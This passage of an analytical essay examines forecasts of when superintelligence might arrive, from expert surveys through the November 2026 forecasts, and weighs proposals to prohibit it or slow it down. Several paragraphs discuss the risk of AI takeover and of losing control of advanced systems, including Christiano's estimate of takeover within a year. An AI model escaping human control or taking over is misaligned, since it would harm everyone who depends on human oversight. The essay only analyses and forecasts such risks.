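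The experts' answers about 2100 depended on the question's wording. When asked about tasks, they considered human-level AI more likely than not well before then, but when asked about occupations, they put the date for even odds after 2100 in all three surveys. This framing effect supports "we simply don't know" better than the disagreement Tegmark cites, because researchers with firm grounds for a date wouldn't move it by seventy years when somebody rephrased the question.

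### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Apart from Etzioni's, these polls are mainly about human-level AI. Tegmark's use of the dates requires superintelligence to follow almost at once, but most researchers doubted that it would. Müller and Bostrom asked how soon after human-level AI machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median chance was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. Grace's team asked a similar question in three surveys. The median chance within two years was 10% in all three, and the chance within thirty years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023.

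A rough forecast for superintelligence comes from multiplying the two steps. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave human-level AI a 90% chance by 2075 and superintelligence a 75% chance within thirty years of it. Since 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675, the chance of superintelligence by 2105 is about two in three. The same sum for each group gives quite different answers:

| Group | Median year for a 90% chance of human-level AI | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years | Product |
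|---|---|---|---|
| General-intelligence conferences | 2065 | 90% | 81% by 2095 |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 2080 | 60% | 54% by 2110 |
| Greek AI association | 2093 | 55% | 50% by 2123 |
| Most-cited authors | 2070 | 50% | 45% by 2100 |
| All respondents | 2075 | 75% | 68% by 2105 |

These products are only illustrative, because the two medians may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2075 at 95%, 90% and 40%, and the chance of the second step at 20%, 75% and 90%, in the same order. The medians are 90% and 75%, as in the survey, and their product is 67.5%. But the experts' own combined forecasts for superintelligence are 19%, 67.5% and 36%, and the median of those is only 36%.

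The sum also omits cases in which human-level AI arrives after 2075 and superintelligence follows quickly, or in which human-level AI arrives early and superintelligence takes more than thirty years to follow. These omissions make the result too low, while excluding the "never" answers and assuming that nothing disrupts science make it too high.

### What disagreement does and doesn't justify

If informed people's answers range from a few years to never, nobody can cite expert opinion as proof that superintelligence by 2100 is certain or impossible. This doesn't show that nobody knows, since one expert might have excellent reasons and the others might be wrong. The experts' own uncertainty is better evidence of ignorance. Müller and Bostrom's median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance are 53 years apart, and the median expert in 2026 gave a 20% chance that the panel wouldn't recognise AGI this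 century.

The experts' probabilities are also imprecise, and AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

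But "we simply don't know" would be just as true if every expert had put the chance at 5%, or at 95%. That difference doesn't affect Tegmark's case for starting safety research, which requires only a chance above zero, but it matters to a government deciding how much to spend or how urgently to act. The surveys available by the time he published *Life 3.0* included estimates that such a government could use. On the usual wording, researchers thought human-level AI more likely than not by about the middle of the century, and Müller and Bostrom's figures put the chance of superintelligence by about 2100 at between just under one in two and four in five, depending on the group. "Decades, centuries or never" doesn't indicate which outcome is more likely, although three-quarters of the fellows who answered Etzioni expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

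## How the answer "decades, centuries or never" has aged

Nobody can prove either rejected claim right or wrong before 2100, but FLI's answer to both could turn out wrong much sooner. "Decades" means at least two, so counting from August 2016, it starts in August 2036. The word "may" on the graphic doesn't strictly exclude an earlier date, but a reader who sees "decades" as the nearest of three possibilities will assume that nothing nearer deserves attention. Tegmark encouraged this by adding that most people who worried about superhuman AI guessed it was "at least decades away".

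As of December 2026, nobody has built superintelligence, so the answer has held for just over half of the twenty years that "decades" implies at a minimum. Some prominent forecasters doubt that it will hold through 2027.

Today's AI systems are very different from the ones the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had in mind. FLI's longer page still describes today's AI as "narrow", meaning that people design each system for a single job, such as recognising faces or driving a car. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) recounts that in 2026 AI systems solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, helped a mathematician prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, and found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) nevertheless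 calls OpenAI's GPT-6 "narrow intelligence", because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't do his video editor's job.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In *Quickly, There's No Time* (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected several new forecasts. Many of the forecasters were reacting to a 5 November report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Its researchers had spent three months inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it historically had, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

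Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. This small nonprofit became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent within the year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to mean that AI's own contribution had raised progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. They then estimated in several ways when AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers. Most of these methods extended a recent trend. Extending the trend in Anthropic's published data on the share of its research tasks at each level of automation gave late 2027, and extending the trend in the speed-ups that staff reported in their own work gave mid-2028. The group's full model, which also counts the extra progress that automation brings, gave a median of February 2027 when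 limited to runs that matched the 1.7 figure.

Paul Christiano has led safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, and recently joined OpenAI's board. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that AI systems might soon be so capable that people "would have very little chance of competing with them or controlling them". He put the risk of an AI takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%.

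Patel had just shortened his own forecast. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was "at least the better part of a decade" away, but AI's results in mathematics changed his mind, as he explains in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). AI does best on well-defined problems with checkable answers, and he thinks AI research consists largely of such problems, because a new training method either produces a better model or doesn't. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project together with a sceptic, Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind.

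| Forecaster | Date in November 2026 | What would exist | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | 10th | AI researchers so good that a company would rather have them alone than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | 10th | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
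| Patel | 13th | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | Expected by 2030; no figure |
| Christiano, to Patel | 16th | AI much better than humans at almost everything | About one in three within a year |
| Mowshowitz | 18th | AI that can take over AI research | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo, to Patel | 27th | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
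| Erdil, to Patel | 27th | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |

Of these descriptions, Christiano's is closest to what FLI meant by superintelligence in 2016. An AI that equals the best experts in every field is nearer to human-level AI, and the AI Futures Project has itself used "AGI" for that milestone. Patel's subtitle is "superintelligence by 2030", but his text describes this lower standard. Tegmark had conflated the two in much the same way. Patel does at least argue that the gap between them is short, because he expects automated research to compress years of progress into one.

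### The sceptics' reply

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings when they came out, but grew uneasy about the conclusions people were drawing from them. Tadepalli's most important objection, in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), is that METR studied only the automation of AI research. An automated researcher might still have trouble producing an AI that beats the best lawyers or managers, because the data needed to train it lies outside AI research. People with long timelines usually expect this difficulty to cause the delay, and METR found nothing that should change their minds.

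He also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. When researchers become more productive, a sensible company gives them more computing power for experiments, and the extra experiments also speed up progress. In one model he cites, doubling this computing power relative to its trend would make overall progress 24% faster with no additional help from AI.

His third objection concerns how much AI helps each researcher. In informal Slack polls, which they answered by clicking on emoji, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them up to twelve times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier used a more modest figure of seven. He now calculates that if seven were right, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues to keep the newest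 models, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times. The comparison is a little unfair, because OpenAI asked them to weigh the newest models against the older GPT-5.2, not against having no AI. Still, the gap is a good reason to distrust the Slack figures.

Erdil disagrees with Kokotajlo about feedback. Kokotajlo expects AI researchers to keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of computing power, with each improvement speeding up the next, so that ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence for such a loop is too weak to justify high confidence. His median date for full automation is 2040, four years after the earliest date on FLI's graphic. But he also gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, so his list of possibilities would have to include "years".

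Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, concedes that their best arguments show at most that the believers are wrong about speed and scale. He counts the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics. Pinker expressed doubts about AI doom scenarios in a 2018 book and returned to them at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

Recent history favours people who expected rapid progress in what AI can do. In 2022 a group of superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares forecasts with eighteen months of results and finds that superforecasters underestimated progress most, while AI experts also expected it to be too slow. Company leaders were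 mostly the exception, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Predictions of harm have done worse. Nathan Lambert's *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, recalls that the main risks people debated in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule. Neither record covers superintelligence, and an AI that wins mathematics medals could still be a long way from running a company.

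### Estimates that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have not moved steadily closer. Even in April 2025, its forecasters considered 2027 only the most likely single year, and their medians were "somewhat longer", as Pinker notes. The median can fall years after the most likely year. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10% reaches even odds only at the end of 2030.

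By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had lengthened their forecasts. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI fully automates coding by early 2027, but Kokotajlo's median forecast for that step was now late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

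In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought the two medians forward again, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because AI had improved at programming faster than expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the dates had barely changed and that better methods had made the forecasters "somewhat more confident". At the time, even Kokotajlo's forecast, the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November, but twelve weeks later the forecasters concluded that it was.

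When something happens that a model gave less than a 4% chance, the model is probably wrong, and the group hasn't worked out why. The November dates are therefore less reliable than their precision suggests, although several simpler methods gave similar answers. This is good evidence for Tegmark's "we simply don't know", at least about the year, but weaker evidence for "decades". Even the latest of these medians for automated coding, Lifland's early 2032, left four years for the remaining steps before FLI's earliest date.

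### FLI's own change of position

The Future of Life Institute has abandoned both the answer on its graphic and the policy that went with it. The policy appears on its longer page, which describes a race between the power of technology and the wisdom with which people manage it. For AI, the institute writes, the best way to win "is not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter" by supporting safety research.

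In March 2023 FLI published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. In October 2025 FLI went further with its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably. Signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, several Nobel laureates, and public figures as different as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

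FLI's website misleadingly dates the press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* 27 March 2026. In it, Hardin (2026) announces that FLI launched the initiative "today", and the launch was on 22 October 2025, so the March date must be from a later upload.

The release also puts superintelligence "less than ten years away" and attributes this to "leading AI experts". From October 2025, that means before October 2035, ten months before the earliest date on the graphic. Many leading experts did think so, but FLI's main point had once been that leading experts disagreed, and they still did. In the last large survey before the statement, the forecast was even odds that AI would do every task better than people by 2047.

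Some of the shift comes from a change in definition. In the release, superintelligence means AI that can outperform "all humans at most cognitive tasks". On the longer page, AGI would outperform humans "at nearly every cognitive task". The newer definition covers more people but fewer tasks, so FLI now uses "superintelligence" for something close to what it used to call AGI. Bengio's often-quoted "just a few years" refers to a still weaker capability. He says in the release that AI "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks" in that time, which is much easier than surpassing everyone.

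On 31 August 2026 the old text was still online, including the phrases "narrow" AI, "not to impede" and "at least decades away". In 2016, "at least decades away" fairly described when worried people expected superhuman AI. Ten years later, FLI's website still described as a myth the idea that such people think superhuman AI is only a few years away, although FLI itself was warning that it was less than ten years away.

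FLI could defend the change without abandoning its earlier reasoning. Tegmark argued in 2016 that the safety problems might take decades to solve. If superintelligence was also decades away, starting the research early might be enough. If it is less than ten years away, even faster research probably won't finish in time, and the only other way to solve the problems first is to slow the technology. The release doesn't put it that way, and says the signatories want "controllable AI tools" rather than a general slowdown. Stuart Russell, who signed, denied that the statement was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Even so, a company that couldn't meet the conditions would have to stop trying to build superintelligence.

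### Whether people could choose not to build it

Tegmark objected to "inevitable" in 2016 because nobody knew enough about the technology to be sure. That objection is weaker if the November forecasters are even roughly right, because anyone who expects AI to take over AI research in 2027 must be fairly sure of superintelligence by 2100, provided the work continues. The more important objection now is that people might decide to stop the work, a possibility FLI's prohibition depends on.

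The AI Futures Project also wants governments and companies to intervene, but it thinks they can delay superintelligence but not prevent it. In July 2026, the group proposed a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. Under the proposal, the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", with several companies in several countries advancing gradually. Companies would publish everything except their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, so that outsiders could check their work. Kokotajlo argues that the delay would give society more time to prepare.

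The two proposals lead to different answers about 2100. If the AI Futures plan worked, superintelligence would arrive around 2040, and "decades" would prove correct because governments had arranged it. FLI's prohibition has no end date, so the answer would be "never" if scientists never agreed that superintelligence was safe or the public never accepted it. FLI's poll suggests that public acceptance matters, since 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only the AI Futures plan explains how anyone would enforce restraint, as FLI's one-sentence statement mentions no government, treaty or inspector.

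Critics reply that competition makes restraint unworkable, because whoever stops will hand the lead to somebody who doesn't. Bostrom made a version of this argument at Asilomar, and the politics of 2026 have made it stronger. The 2040 plan faces a gridlocked Congress, an administration that has only just come round to AI safety, and tense relations with China. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was still "good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. Christiano adds that if a laboratory built very powerful AI and held it back for safety reasons, thieves might steal the system or the methods behind it.

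But the danger of theft is a poor reason to go faster. If a rival's quickest route to superintelligence is to steal American work, each American advance gives it more to steal. Christiano therefore wants laboratories to halt work on better algorithms until they can protect the results. "I think they should stop that right now," he said in a public lecture, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). A halt works only against a rival that depends on theft, because one that could reach superintelligence through its own research would have to agree to stop as well. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether it is time to pause, but both told Patel that continuing to antagonise China makes no sense if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

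The argument from competition shows that restraint would be difficult, not that superintelligence is inevitable. The November forecasts can't show inevitability either, because the AI Futures Project and Christiano assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down. If the chance of AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 50% on that assumption, and the chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it is 20%, then the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The chance of a slowdown matters far more over the seventy-odd years to 2100, and none of these forecasters has estimated it.
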